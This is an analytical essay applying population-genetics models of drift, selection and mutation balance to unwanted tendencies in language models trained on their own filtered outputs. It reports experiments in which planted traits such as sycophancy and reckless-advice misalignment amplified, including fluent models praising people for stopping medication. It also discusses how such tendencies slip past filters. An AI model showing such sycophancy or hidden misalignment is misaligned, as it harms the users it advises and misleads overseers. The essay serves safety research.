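| 1,000 | 0.4 points | about 2 in a billion | 10.5 | about 4 in ten billion |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | practically zero | 105 | practically zero |

With no selection, every figure in the last column would be 2%. At *N* = 100, the weak filter cuts the chance of takeover to 0.6%. At *N* = 10,000, it almost eliminates the risk, although it takes hundreds of rounds to bring the share down. *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* describes a corresponding effect for harmful mutations, whose chance of fixation falls exponentially as the population grows.

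A large sample helps whichever variant the filter favours. Suppose the filter rejected 4% of unwanted outputs and 5% of clean ones, a difference that few developers would notice. Then *s* would be about −0.0105, and the chance of the unwanted tendency taking over would be about 5% with 100 outputs per round but over 98% with 10,000. Collecting more data therefore reduces the risk from chance but increases the risk from a small filter bias towards unwanted outputs.

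### When selection is too weak to matter

If *Ns* is well below 1, the chance of fixation is approximately *p* − *Nsp*(1 − *p*), which is close to *p*, the chance without the filter. The filter therefore lowers the chance of fixation by about *N* times the amount it lowers *p* in one round. This reduction is small if *N* and *s* are both small.

No sharp boundary separates drift from selection. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* treats mutations as effectively neutral when population size times the selection coefficient is far below 1, and as governed by selection when it is far above 10. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, put the crossover for haploids at about *s* = 1/(2*N*). They also show that the usual results need modifying if competing variants affect the total population size. A developer who generates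 outputs until a fixed number have passed the filter avoids this complication.

Ohta's nearly neutral theory of evolution deals with mutations near the boundary. Kimura had argued that most genetic changes that spread through a species are neutral, with no effect on survival or reproduction. Ohta proposed that many mutations are instead slightly harmful, with selection coefficients close to the reciprocal of the population size. Selection removes these mutations from a large population, but some spread by chance in a small one. Harmful changes should therefore accumulate faster in small populations. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* reports such a pattern in bacteria that live inside other organisms. Across their genomes, a larger share of protein changes replace one amino acid with a chemically different one.

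Under this theory, whether a mutation counts as neutral depends on the population size as well as on the mutation. The same is true of a tendency in self-training. In a project that keeps 221 outputs per round, a tendency with an *s* of 0.001 has an *Ns* of about 0.2, and chance would determine whether it spreads or vanishes. In a project that keeps 10,000, the same tendency has an *Ns* of 10, and the filter would almost certainly remove it eventually.

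The biologist Michael Lynch applied similar reasoning to the limits of biological precision. Most mutations do harm, so selection usually favours more accurate copying of DNA, yet no species copies it perfectly. Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*, propose that drift sets the limit. The lower the mutation rate, the smaller the advantage of reducing it further. Eventually the advantage is too small for selection to act on, and the rate stops falling at what Lynch calls the drift barrier. Larger populations should reach lower mutation rates before this happens.

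The broad evidence fits the drift-barrier hypothesis. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that mutation rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to effective population size, which varies a thousandfold across the tree of life. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) finds that the amount of coding DNA also matters, because more coding DNA means more targets for harmful mutations. Some single-celled organisms with large populations and large genomes seem to have evolved lower mutation rates than any known in bacteria. But according to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?*, it is less clear whether the hypothesis explains differences within mammals, or even within vertebrates.

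In self-training, the barrier is the smallest disadvantage a filter can impose and still have a reliable effect. With 10,000 independent outputs per round, the barrier is an *s* of roughly 0.00005, far below anything a developer could measure. If a tendency survives many rounds at that scale, the filter probably exerts no selection on it or retraining keeps restoring it, and drift is an unlikely cause. Drift is a better explanation when there are few independent outputs, which can happen even in a large training set.

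### Counting independent outputs

Ten thousand copies of one output carry no more information about the model than a single copy. Real training sets have a milder version of this problem, because attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent outputs that would produce the same sampling noise as the actual training set, and it replaces *N* in all the formulas above.

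If each task contributes *m* outputs, and the correlation between two outputs from one task is ρ, the effective size is

*N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer keeps four attempts at each of 2,500 tasks. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they show the tendency, the 10,000 outputs have as much sampling noise as 4,000 independent ones. If attempts at the same task always agree, they have as much as 2,500 independent ones.

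A harsh filter shrinks the effective sample size in two ways. First, noise depends on how many outputs survive, so generating 60,000 and keeping 10,000 gives the noise of 10,000 at best. Second, a correctness check keeps many attempts at easy tasks and few at hard ones, which gives the easy tasks more influence on the total. If there are 1,000 tasks, attempts at the same task always agree, and every task supplies ten of the 10,000 kept outputs, the effective size is 1,000. If 100 easy tasks instead supply half of the outputs and the other 900 share the rest equally, it drops to about 360. Capping the number of kept outputs per task would recover most of this loss.

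All this assumes that each round draws new tasks. If a developer reuses the same tasks, differences between them add no noise, but each task may have its own small population of outputs. Seddik and colleagues point out that a model with many contexts gets few samples of each, so collapse within any one context can happen quickly. Their simple model learns every context separately, but a real language model generalises from one task to another. The effective population size for a given tendency therefore probably lies between the number of outputs per task and the size of the whole training set, and the number of training examples is not enough to determine it.

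### An experiment with no filter

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran the kind of loop that this theory describes, with nothing to select against the unwanted behaviour. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They planted seven traits in language models:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, planted with examples of reckless financial advice
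- hopelessness
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- a gloomy view of the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, which they scored as general cautiousness

Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned an initial model on a few examples of the trait to produce a seed model. The seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and its answers became the next training set. In most experiments, each cycle restarted from the initial model, so the trait could reach the next model only through the data. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, and separately for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplifying if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or any later one.

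These scores measure intensity as well as frequency, so they aren't the same as the share *p*. But the neutral theory still roughly predicts that the trait should stay steady when training sets are large and drift when they are small.

The results roughly matched this expectation. With 250 or 1,000 sampled answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed about constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Small samples gave erratic results. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each cycle sampled 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

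The experiment gave similar results with free-form documents instead of chat answers. Roe and colleagues tested bliss, misalignment and the NVIDIA view on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of 270 runs, 12 amplified the trait: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for NVIDIA. In the clearest examples, the trait grew with 30 sampled documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50.

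Across all the experiments that trained on imitation alone, traits decayed much more often than they grew. Drift alone would leave the average unchanged, so the models probably also lost traits at some rate by copying them imperfectly.

When traits did grow, the text usually became incoherent. The lucky model that scored close to the maximum mostly repeated emojis associated with luck, and hopeless models apologized over and over. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because some of those models stayed fluent on the surface while praising people for stopping their medication.

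### Drift or optimisation noise?

Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the amplifying chat runs with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They kept the original seed model in one set of replicas and retrained it in the other.

| Trait | Amplified, seed model kept | Amplified, seed model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA view | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
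| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the previous model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The growth was clearly fragile, and two kinds of randomness could explain why. Drift comes from which answers a model happens to produce for the next training set. Optimisation noise comes from the training process, since changing the order of the examples, for instance, can produce a different model from the same data. The replicas changed the sampling and training seeds together, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

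The effect of sample size looks like drift. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the typical sampling error per cycle is about 9 points with 30 answers, 3 points with 250 and less than 2 with 1,000. Over half a dozen cycles of 30 answers each, a 15-point rise could easily happen by chance. However, a larger sample also gives the model more training steps, which might make the results steadier regardless of sampling error.

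The sharp difference between 24 and 26 seed examples may mean very little. Roe and colleagues chose these cases to replicate because the tendency had amplified in them, and results chosen that way often fail to repeat. The tendency did not amplify in any of the 20 replicas, even with the seed model kept, so the original growth was probably due to chance.

There is better evidence of a training problem for the retrained seed models. The seed model's score rose from the 5% level with 14 hopelessness examples to above the 40% level with 16 and above 80% with 18. So close to a tipping point, a model trained with a different random seed could fail to pick up the trait, leaving nothing to amplify. The single success in 170 therefore reflects how unreliably a handful of examples instills a trait more than how the trait fares in later cycles.

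Drift alone doesn't explain the results for hopelessness. It grew in 36 of 60 replicas that kept the seed model, while all the other traits together grew in only 7 of 110. Drift shouldn't favour growth over decline, so something else probably made hopelessness grow. One possible cause is the repetitive text in the loops of apology, which may be easy for a model to learn and then repeat even more.

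A better test would be to train several models with different seeds on one fixed set of answers, and several more with the same seed on freshly sampled sets. The spread within the first group would measure optimisation noise, and the extra spread in the second would measure drift. Varying the number of answers while keeping the number of training steps constant would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of longer training.

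### How preference training selects for a trait

The traits grew far more reliably when Roe and colleagues switched to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and makes answers like the chosen one more probable relative to answers like the rejected one. In their main version, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Each cycle also continued from the latest model's weights instead of restarting. They meant this setup to represent a company that keeps updating a deployed model while its users keep preferring the newest version.

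The lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle, across a range of training settings. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew.

In this set-up, answers were chosen only because they came from a newer model, and no one judged the traits. The newer model showed the trait more often than the initial one, so the trait was more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones, and training pushed the model towards it. The trait therefore had a higher relative fitness than its absence, and *s* was negative.

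The growth compounds when each training cycle continues from the latest model. Let *r* be the latest model's odds of showing the trait divided by the initial model's odds. Suppose that a cycle multiplies its starting model's odds by *r*^ε, where ε is larger for longer or more aggressive training. Continuing from the latest model changes the ratio from *r* to *r*^(1 + ε). Restarting from the initial model, whose ratio is 1, gives only *r*^ε.

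Suppose the initial model shows the trait in 2% of outputs, the seed model shows it in 5%, and ε is 0.5. With continual training, the share rises to about 8%, 15%, 33% and 71% over four cycles. With restarts, it falls to about 3.2%, 2.5% and 2.2% over the first three. The factor that multiplies the odds each round grows as the trait spreads, because the chosen and rejected answers become increasingly different. With a fixed filter, that factor would stay the same.

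The measured results follow the same pattern. When Roe and colleagues restarted each DPO cycle from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one, which should make ε larger. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle, which the simple rule doesn't explain. Under continual training, the traits kept growing when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial one, because that model still showed somewhat less of the trait than the latest one.

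In a continual version of the document experiment, where the models only imitated their own text, Roe and colleagues found that carrying weights forward did not by itself amplify the trait. Without rejected examples, training did not favor text with the trait over text without it.

Continual DPO also damaged the text less. In most of the lucky runs that amplified the tendency, coherence scores stayed high, though three runs with aggressive settings degraded badly. Sentences became much shorter, so a developer who tracked sentence length might notice a change that the coherence scores didn't reflect. Roe and colleagues consider this the most concerning of their settings, because a model can become more biased while still seeming to work.

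The experiments used small datasets, single-turn prompts and two model families, so the results may not carry over to the largest training pipelines. The main recommendation is to limit how many preference-training cycles build on one another before restarting from the initial model. Restarting worked in these experiments because the traits were planted after the initial model existed. If that model had shown a trait just as often, the chosen and rejected answers would both have contained it, and restarting would not have reduced it.

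## How retraining reintroduces a tendency the filter removes

When every round restarts from a model that already has an unwanted tendency, retraining can put back part of what the filter has just removed. Unlike drift, retraining can restore the tendency even after it has disappeared.

The reintroduction rate, *u*, is the fraction of clean behaviour that retraining turns into unwanted behaviour in each round. It plays the part of the mutation rate in genetics. (In Kimura's formula, *u*(*p*) meant the chance of fixation. From here on, *u* is always the reintroduction rate.)

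### Where removal and reintroduction balance

Suppose that the training set is large enough to ignore drift, and that each round filters first and retrains afterwards. The filter passes unwanted outputs only 1 − *s* times as often as clean ones, which raises the clean share from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *sp*). Retraining then turns a fraction *u* of the clean behaviour unwanted, so the next model's clean share is

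(1 − *p*) × (1 − *u*)/(1 − *sp*)

The share stops changing when *sp* equals *u*, that is, when

*p* = *u*/*s*

Geneticists call this point mutation–selection balance. The tendency's share grows when it is below this point, because retraining adds more than the filter removes, and shrinks when it is above. The share therefore ends up at *u*/*s* from any starting value below 100%.

This works only if *u* is smaller than *s*. Otherwise, the clean share shrinks every round until all outputs show the tendency, even though the filter rejects unwanted outputs more often than clean ones.

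If *u* = 0.001, retraining turns one clean output in a thousand into an unwanted one. With the strong filter from the earlier example (*d* = 30%, *f* = 5%), the tendency then settles at about 0.4% of outputs. With the weak filter (*d* = 6%, *f* = 5%), it settles at about 9.5%, so a tendency that starts at 2% grows. At 2%, the weak filter lowers the number of unwanted outputs per 10,000 by about 2, while retraining raises it by almost 10.

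| Round | Strong filter | Weak filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.58% | 2.08% | 2.10% |
| 10 | 0.46% | 2.74% | 2.98% |
| 20 | 0.38% | 3.40% | 3.94% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 6.8% | 11.3% |
| Eventually | 0.38% | 9.5% | 100% |

The weak filter slightly slows the rise in the tendency's share, but the share still grows from 2% to 2.7% over ten rounds. A developer who watched this rise might wrongly conclude that the filter favours the tendency.

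Each round multiplies the distance between the tendency's odds and their balance by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *u*). This distance halves in a little over two rounds under the strong filter and in about 72 under the weak one. Most self-training projects would therefore end long before the odds reached their balance under a weak filter.

Since *s* can't exceed 1, no filter can hold the share below *u*. Even if a perfect filter removes every unwanted output, retraining makes new ones. Once *s* is close to 1, a developer can only lower the share further by reducing *u*.

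In 1935, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used this reasoning in reverse to estimate how often the haemophilia mutation arises. He knew roughly how common the disease was and how far it reduced the number of children that affected men had. A developer could similarly estimate *u* by multiplying *s* by the tendency's share once that share has stopped changing. If the strong filter held a tendency at 1%, *u* would be about 0.0026.

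### When retraining also loses the tendency

Retraining can fail to copy unwanted behaviour as well as create it. The loss rate, *v*, is the fraction of unwanted behaviour that retraining turns clean in each round, apart from any filtering. If *p*′ is the tendency's share among the kept outputs, the next model's share is

*u*(1 − *p*′) + (1 − *v*)*p*′

With no filter, *p*′ equals *p*, and the share settles at *u*/(*u* + *v*). With a filter, the balance for a rare tendency is about

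*u*/(*s* + *v*)

provided that *s* and *v* are both small. For other cases, the exact balance is the smaller solution of *sp*² − (*s* + *u* + *v* − *sv*)*p* + *u* = 0.

Suppose *u* is again 0.001 and *v* is 0.049. The share then settles at 2% without a filter, 1.7% with the weak filter and 0.33% with the strong one. The loss rate lowers the balance only slightly under the strong filter, from 0.38% to 0.33%. Under the weak filter it lowers the balance from 9.5% to 1.7%, and it also keeps the share from ever reaching 100%, because some unwanted behaviour always turns clean again.

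A low and steady share is therefore poor evidence that a filter works. In this example, the share would have stayed at 2% even without the weak filter. Haldane's method also fails here. *sp* includes only what the filter removes, so using it to estimate *u* would give less than a fifth of the true value. A developer could test whether the filter is keeping the share low by switching it off for several rounds and watching whether the share rises.

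### Where the two rates come from

The starting weights are one source of both rates. Suppose every round begins from a common checkpoint that shows the tendency in a share π of its outputs, and training carries the model most of the way from π to *p*′, leaving a fraction *m* of the distance uncovered. The new share is then

(1 − *m*)*p*′ + *m*π

which is the same as having *u* = *m*π and *v* = *m*(1 − π). A checkpoint with a 2% tendency and training that covers 95% of the distance give exactly the rates used above, *u* = 0.001 and *v* = 0.049. Real training doesn't move every behaviour along a straight line like this, but the formula shows why a common checkpoint can both restore a tendency and limit its growth.

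If each round continues from the latest model, incomplete training weakens selection but doesn't reintroduce the tendency, as it does when weights don't carry over. The model's share ends up partway between its value before filtering and its value in the filtered data, so the round keeps only a fraction 1 − *m* of the change the filter made.

Other stages of training can raise *u*, such as ByteDance's reuse of rejected trajectories or a later reinforcement-learning stage that rewards the tendency. Teacher models and human demonstrators may also have the tendency. In Roe and colleagues' runs, however, traits mostly decayed when models only imitated their own text, which suggests that *v* usually exceeded *u* there. Adding clean real data in each round raises *v* further.

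A tendency can also spread from one kind of prompt to another, as the goblin habit did. If a filter catches the tendency on some prompts but misses it on others, training on the second group can keep reintroducing it in the first. In that case *u* isn't constant, because it depends on how common the tendency is on the prompts where the filter misses it.

### Learners with expectations

Cognitive scientists studied a similar loop, called iterated learning, before language models existed. One person learns a language from another's speech, and the next person learns from theirs. Mathematical models of this process mostly assume Bayesian learners, who begin with a prior (expectations expressed as probabilities) and update it on what they hear to get a posterior.

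Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, modeled a learner who hears an object named *N* times, each time with one of two words. The learner's prior is a beta distribution, from a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Depending on its settings, it can represent an expectation that both words are about equally common, an expectation that one dominates, or no particular expectation. The learner takes the posterior mean as the probability of using each word, then names the object *N* times for the next learner.

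In *Words as alleles* (2010), the same two researchers proved that a chain of such learners is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of drift, and the 2009 paper identifies the version with mutation. The models are equivalent because producing *N* namings with a fixed probability is the same as drawing *N* balls from an urn, and the prior changes the proportions in the urn exactly as mutation does.

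To see this for an unwanted tendency, suppose the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and *x* of the *N* training outputs show the tendency. The posterior mean is

(*x* + *a*)/(*N* + *a* + *b*)

Writing *p*′ for *x*/*N*, this is equal to

*p*′ × (*N* + *a*)/(*N* + *a* + *b*) + (1 − *p*′) × *a*/(*N* + *a* + *b*)

The second term is clean behaviour that has become unwanted, and the first is unwanted behaviour that has survived copying. So

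*u* = *a*/(*N* + *a* + *b*) and *v* = *b*/(*N* + *a* + *b*)

(Reali and Griffiths call their estimate the most probable hypothesis. For a beta distribution the most probable value and the mean generally differ, and this derivation needs the mean.)

The learner behaves as if every training set contained *a* extra unwanted outputs and *b* extra clean ones. Larger training sets dilute these imaginary outputs. If *a* and *b* are both 1, which corresponds to a uniform prior over the share of unwanted outputs, *u* is about 1% with 100 outputs and 0.01% with 10,000. Ignoring drift, the weak filter would hold the tendency at about 27% with 221 outputs per round and at 0.9% with 10,000.

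A large training set therefore reduces both drift and reintroduction. It is uncertain how far this applies to a neural network. A network has no explicit *a* and *b*, and its pull towards old behaviour depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as the amount of data.

Without a filter, the tendency's average share moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), the mean of the prior, but drift keeps changing the share in each lineage. For a symmetric prior, Reali and Griffiths approximate the long-run distribution of the share with another beta distribution, whose parameters are nearly twice the prior's when *N* is large. Standard Wright–Fisher theory extends this to unequal *a* and *b*.

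If *a* and *b* are small, the average can be misleading. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.98, the long-run average is 2%, but retraining adds only about one unwanted output every 50 rounds. The share would be below 0.1% about four-fifths of the time and occasionally far above 2%.

Reali and Griffiths also ran chains of human learners, who matched words to objects. The responses of a single generation showed no bias towards using one word consistently, but after a few generations the bias was obvious. A developer who checks only one round of retraining could miss a reintroduced tendency in the same way. With *u* = 0.001, one round adds less than 0.1 percentage points to a 2% tendency, which is smaller than the typical sampling error of 0.14 points with 10,000 outputs.

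### Sampling a hypothesis or choosing the likeliest

The learners so far estimated a frequency. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied learners who adopt a whole hypothesis, such as one of two languages. Let *q*₁₂ be the chance that someone who learns from a speaker of language 2 acquires language 1, and *q*₂₁ the chance of the opposite mistake. After many generations, the probability that a learner speaks language 1 is

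*q*₁₂/(*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁)

This has the same form as *u*/(*u* + *v*), but here the whole model changes from one state to the other, instead of a fraction of its outputs, as before.

The result depends on how learners choose a language. If they choose at random according to the posterior, Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chain converges to the prior. If a speaker's language already follows the prior distribution, the language and the resulting speech together have exactly the joint distribution that Bayes's rule assumes. A new learner who hears that speech and draws a language from the posterior produces another pair with the same joint distribution, so the new language also follows the prior.

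Chains that start elsewhere also approach the prior, provided that each language can sometimes lead to the other, because every learner applies the prior again while the first speaker's data enter only once. With two languages, the distance to the prior is multiplied by 1 − *q*₁₂ − *q*₂₁ each generation. More data make mistakes rarer, which slows the approach but doesn't change where the chain ends up.

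Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean anything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to learn. For a language model, this would include the pre-trained weights, the architecture and the training method. If self-training converged to the prior, a clean dataset in the first round would have no lasting effect. But their chain has no filter, and when a filter is applied every round, the endpoint depends on both the filter and the prior.

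If learners always choose the most likely hypothesis instead, cultural transmission can turn a weak bias into a strong regularity across languages, as Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) showed in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*. Suppose that, in the two-language example from Griffiths and Kalish, the prior favours language 1 by 60 to 40, the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and each learner hears a single example. Learners who sample from the posterior end up speaking language 1 with 60% probability. For learners who choose the most likely language, the formula gives about 95%.

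The result is still 95% if the prior favours language 1 by only 51 to 49. Half the time, the example fits both languages equally well, so the learner's choice depends on the prior. A learner who samples then picks language 1 51% of the time, while one who maximises picks it every time.

Maximising would help suppress an unwanted tendency if the model is predisposed against it, but would entrench the tendency if the model is predisposed towards it.

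It's less clear which kind of learner a neural network resembles. Griffiths and Kalish mention that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, can be seen as a way of finding the most likely hypothesis. But that hypothesis is a set of weights, which encodes probabilities. If the most likely weights imply a 2% tendency, the model still shows it in 2% of sampled outputs. Retraining seems to magnify a tendency strongly only when the learner must choose between distinct dispositions, such as flattering everyone and flattering no one, with little in between.

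### An early application to language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models that train on their own output. It divides each generation into three phases. In imitation, a new agent learns from its predecessor's examples. In interaction, which serves as the filter, the agent applies what it has learned to a task, and feedback rules out unsuitable hypotheses. In transmission, the agent picks the most likely remaining hypothesis and generates examples for its successor.

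Ren and colleagues' main theorem concerns agents that share one prior. After enough generations, nearly all of an agent's belief rests on a single hypothesis, at a peak (possibly only a local one) of the prior among the hypotheses that the interaction phase allows. Repetition therefore turns a slight preference in the prior into a near certainty, whether the favoured hypothesis is good or is a bad one that the interaction phase permits. If several hypotheses are good, all but one disappear, which Ren and colleagues connect with a loss of creativity. They suggest stopping early or adding examples of the alternatives.

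The theorem makes filtering look more powerful than it is, because its filter excludes a bad hypothesis completely. A real filter rejects individual outputs, and even the strong filter in the running example passes 70% of the unwanted ones. A model can learn the disposition from those, so the filter makes the bad hypothesis less likely without ruling it out. The theorem also doesn't establish how many generations are enough, and a self-training project may run for only a few.

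Ren and colleagues tested the theory on chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, and report that their experiments supported its predictions. In one experiment, a model saw examples of which objects turned on a light, worked out a rule, and wrote new examples for the next generation. The models learned only from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, so this experiment doesn't measure how faithfully fine-tuning copies a tendency.

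### Does gradient descent copy frequencies?

All the formulas above assume that retraining roughly reproduces the proportions in its training set. One objection is that gradient descent does not directly copy these proportions. It changes millions or billions of shared weights, so an adjustment for one prompt can alter the answers to many others.

Part of the answer lies in what the training procedure minimises. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each training example. If a share *p*′ of the examples show the tendency and the model gives the tendency probability θ, the average penalty from this source is

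−*p*′ log θ − (1 − *p*′) log(1 − θ)

which is smallest when θ = *p*′. Training therefore pushes the model towards copying the frequency, although it may stop early or be unable to fit every prompt. The remaining question is how large the errors are and whether they have a consistent direction.

Gilestro tested this in September 2026 by comparing trained networks with the idealised learner that copies frequencies exactly. His simulation of that learner matched the formulas of population genetics to within 0.5%. He then ran real networks through the same loop, using artificial data whose true distribution he knew and images of handwritten digits.

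The networks deviated from exact copying in opposite ways. Two sequence generators, a recurrent network (which processes a sequence step by step) and a feedforward network (which passes information straight through), smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than expected from drift, but also preserved spurious items. A variational autoencoder, which generates images, sharpened the distribution by concentrating on the most common items, and lost diversity faster than expected from drift. It went from producing thirty kinds of digit, some of them rare, to a single blurred shape after fifteen generations of training on its own digits.

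Gilestro could reproduce each departure by adding one adjustable quantity to the exact model. Smoothing corresponds to mutation towards a prior, so it has the same form as *u* and *v*. A model that smooths can show a tendency even when no output in its training set showed it. It may also retain a trace of almost every tendency, so a developer learns little from counting which ones survive and needs to measure their shares.

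Sharpening corresponds to lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model prefers its most probable outputs. In effect, it raises the odds of a tendency to a power *k* greater than 1. If *k* is 1.1, one round reduces the tendency's share from 2% to 1.4%, equivalent to an *s* of about 0.32, which is more than the strong filter achieves. After ten rounds, the share would be about 0.004%.

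However, sharpening can't safely replace a filter, because it makes answers that are already common more common. Suppose a model shows the tendency in 80% of its answers to one kind of prompt, which makes up 2.5% of all prompts, and never shows it elsewhere, so the overall share is again 2%. If the model learns each kind of prompt separately, the same ten rounds of sharpening raise the 80% to 97% and the overall share to 2.4%. Sycophancy might well follow this pattern, since a model can only agree with a false belief when a user expresses one.

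Gilestro's measurements resolve the objection for small networks. These networks don't copy exactly, but their errors have a direction that a simple correction can describe. The direction varied with the type of network, so a developer can't assume whether a new model will smooth or sharpen. His language-model experiments tested model merging and didn't measure this copying bias. The study is a single-author preprint, and AI models wrote the code and ran the experiments under his direction, so independent replication would be valuable.

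The part of the objection about shared weights still holds. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, training on examples of reckless financial advice was enough to make models misaligned more broadly. So a training set can produce behaviour that none of its examples show directly, and a value of *u* measured on one dataset may be wrong for another.

A developer could measure *u* for a given pipeline by retraining on a set from which people had carefully removed every unwanted output, then counting how often the next model still shows the tendency. Retraining on unwanted outputs alone would give *v*, the fraction of the new model's outputs that are clean. Estimating *u* requires a large sample. If *u* is 0.001, a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten unwanted ones, give or take three, while a sample of 500 would most likely contain none.

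## Tendencies that leave little for a filter to detect

Cleaning a training set by hand works only if people can recognise every unwanted output. A tendency can escape both people and automatic filters in three ways. The training prompts may never elicit it. It may affect outputs that look clean. Or the filter may remove nearly all of the bad examples but leave some that seem too few to matter, yet are enough to teach the tendency to the next model.

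### When the prompts don't bring it out

Suppose the training prompts elicit only a fraction *c* of the behaviour that a developer cares about. A filter that catches a fraction *d* of the unwanted outputs it sees then catches only *cd* of that behaviour. The fraction that the prompts don't elicit, 1 − *c*, looks clean, so the filter rejects it only by mistake, at the false-alarm rate *f*. In total, the filter rejects *cd* + (1 − *c*)*f*. Replacing *d* with this total in the formula for *s* gives a selection coefficient of *c* × *s*.

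The table shows how this affects the strong filter from the earlier example (*d* = 30%, *f* = 5%). The last column assumes a reintroduction rate of 0.001.

| Fraction elicited, *c* | Selection coefficient | Rounds to fall from 2% to 0.1%, without reintroduction | Balance with reintroduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.26 | 10 | 0.38% |
| 20% | 0.053 | 56 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 0.013 | 228 | 7.6% |
| 1% | 0.0026 | about 1,140 | 38% |

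If the prompts elicit a twentieth of the behaviour, the strong filter is hardly better than the weak one.

Low values of *c* can arise without any concealment. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that had learned planted false facts. It gave the false answer every time when asked directly, and 94.5% of the time when choosing among eight candidates. In a game where the same facts mattered, it made the choice consistent with them only 21.3% of the time. A filter applied only to the games would therefore have had the tendency to detect about a fifth as often as one applied to answers to direct questions.

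The product *cs* assumes that outputs which hide the disposition pass it on as faithfully as outputs which show it. If the outputs that hide it instead pass on nothing, the effect of filtering depends on how the model generalises. If the model treats all the relevant situations alike, removing the behaviour where it shows removes it everywhere, and selection has its full strength *s*. But drift is also stronger, because only a fraction *c* of the training set carries information about the disposition. With 10,000 outputs and a *c* of 1%, the sampling noise is that of 100 outputs.

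If the model learns each situation separately, the filter removes only the visible part of the tendency, and the hidden part lasts as long as the starting weights carry it. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, since the goblin habit spread from one kind of prompt to others.

### The comparison with recessive genes

Harmful genetic variants can escape selection if they are recessive. People have two copies of most genes, and a recessive variant does harm only in someone with two copies of it. Someone with one copy, called a carrier, is healthy and can pass the variant on.

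If the variant's frequency is *q* and people mate at random, a fraction *q*² of people have two copies. Selection then removes the variant at a rate of about *sq*² per generation, while mutation adds it at rate *u*. The two cancel when

*q* = √(*u*/*s*)

a result that *The population genetics of human disease* credits to Sewall Wright. Suppose a variant kills everyone who has two copies, so that *s* is 1, and that mutation creates it once in a million copies. The ordinary balance *u*/*s* would hold it at one in a million. Because it is recessive, it settles at one in a thousand. At that frequency, 999 of every 1,000 copies are in healthy carriers.

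The filter calculation gives the same answer. Selection acts on a fraction *q* of the copies, so *c* = *q*. The balance is then *q* = *u*/(*qs*), which gives *q* = √(*u*/*s*).

This is also where the comparison fails. A recessive variant hides better as it becomes rarer, because its copies meet less often. In self-training, *c* depends on the prompts and not on how common the tendency is, so the balance is *u*/(*cs*), with no square root. A developer can also raise *c* directly by writing prompts that bring the behaviour out. (Breeders do something similar when they mate related animals, which produces more offspring with two copies and exposes the variant to selection.)

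The square root does apply if a filter has to detect a tendency twice. Suppose a reviewer rejects an odd output only when a second, independent attempt at the same task shows the same tendency. The second attempt will show it with probability of about *p*, so selection weakens as the tendency becomes rare. With *u* = 0.001, the strong filter would then hold the tendency at about 6%, compared with 0.38% if it acted on single outputs.

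Recessive genes also show that a small effect on carriers can matter more than a large effect on the few who show the trait. If carriers of the lethal variant lose just 1% of their fitness, its equilibrium frequency drops from one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand. *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects* argues that such effects mostly set the frequencies of real disease variants. In self-training, if the behaviour appears in 1% of outputs and the strong filter acts on those, the filter contributes 0.0026 to selection. A check with an *s* of only 0.01 that also works on the other 99% of outputs would contribute almost four times as much.

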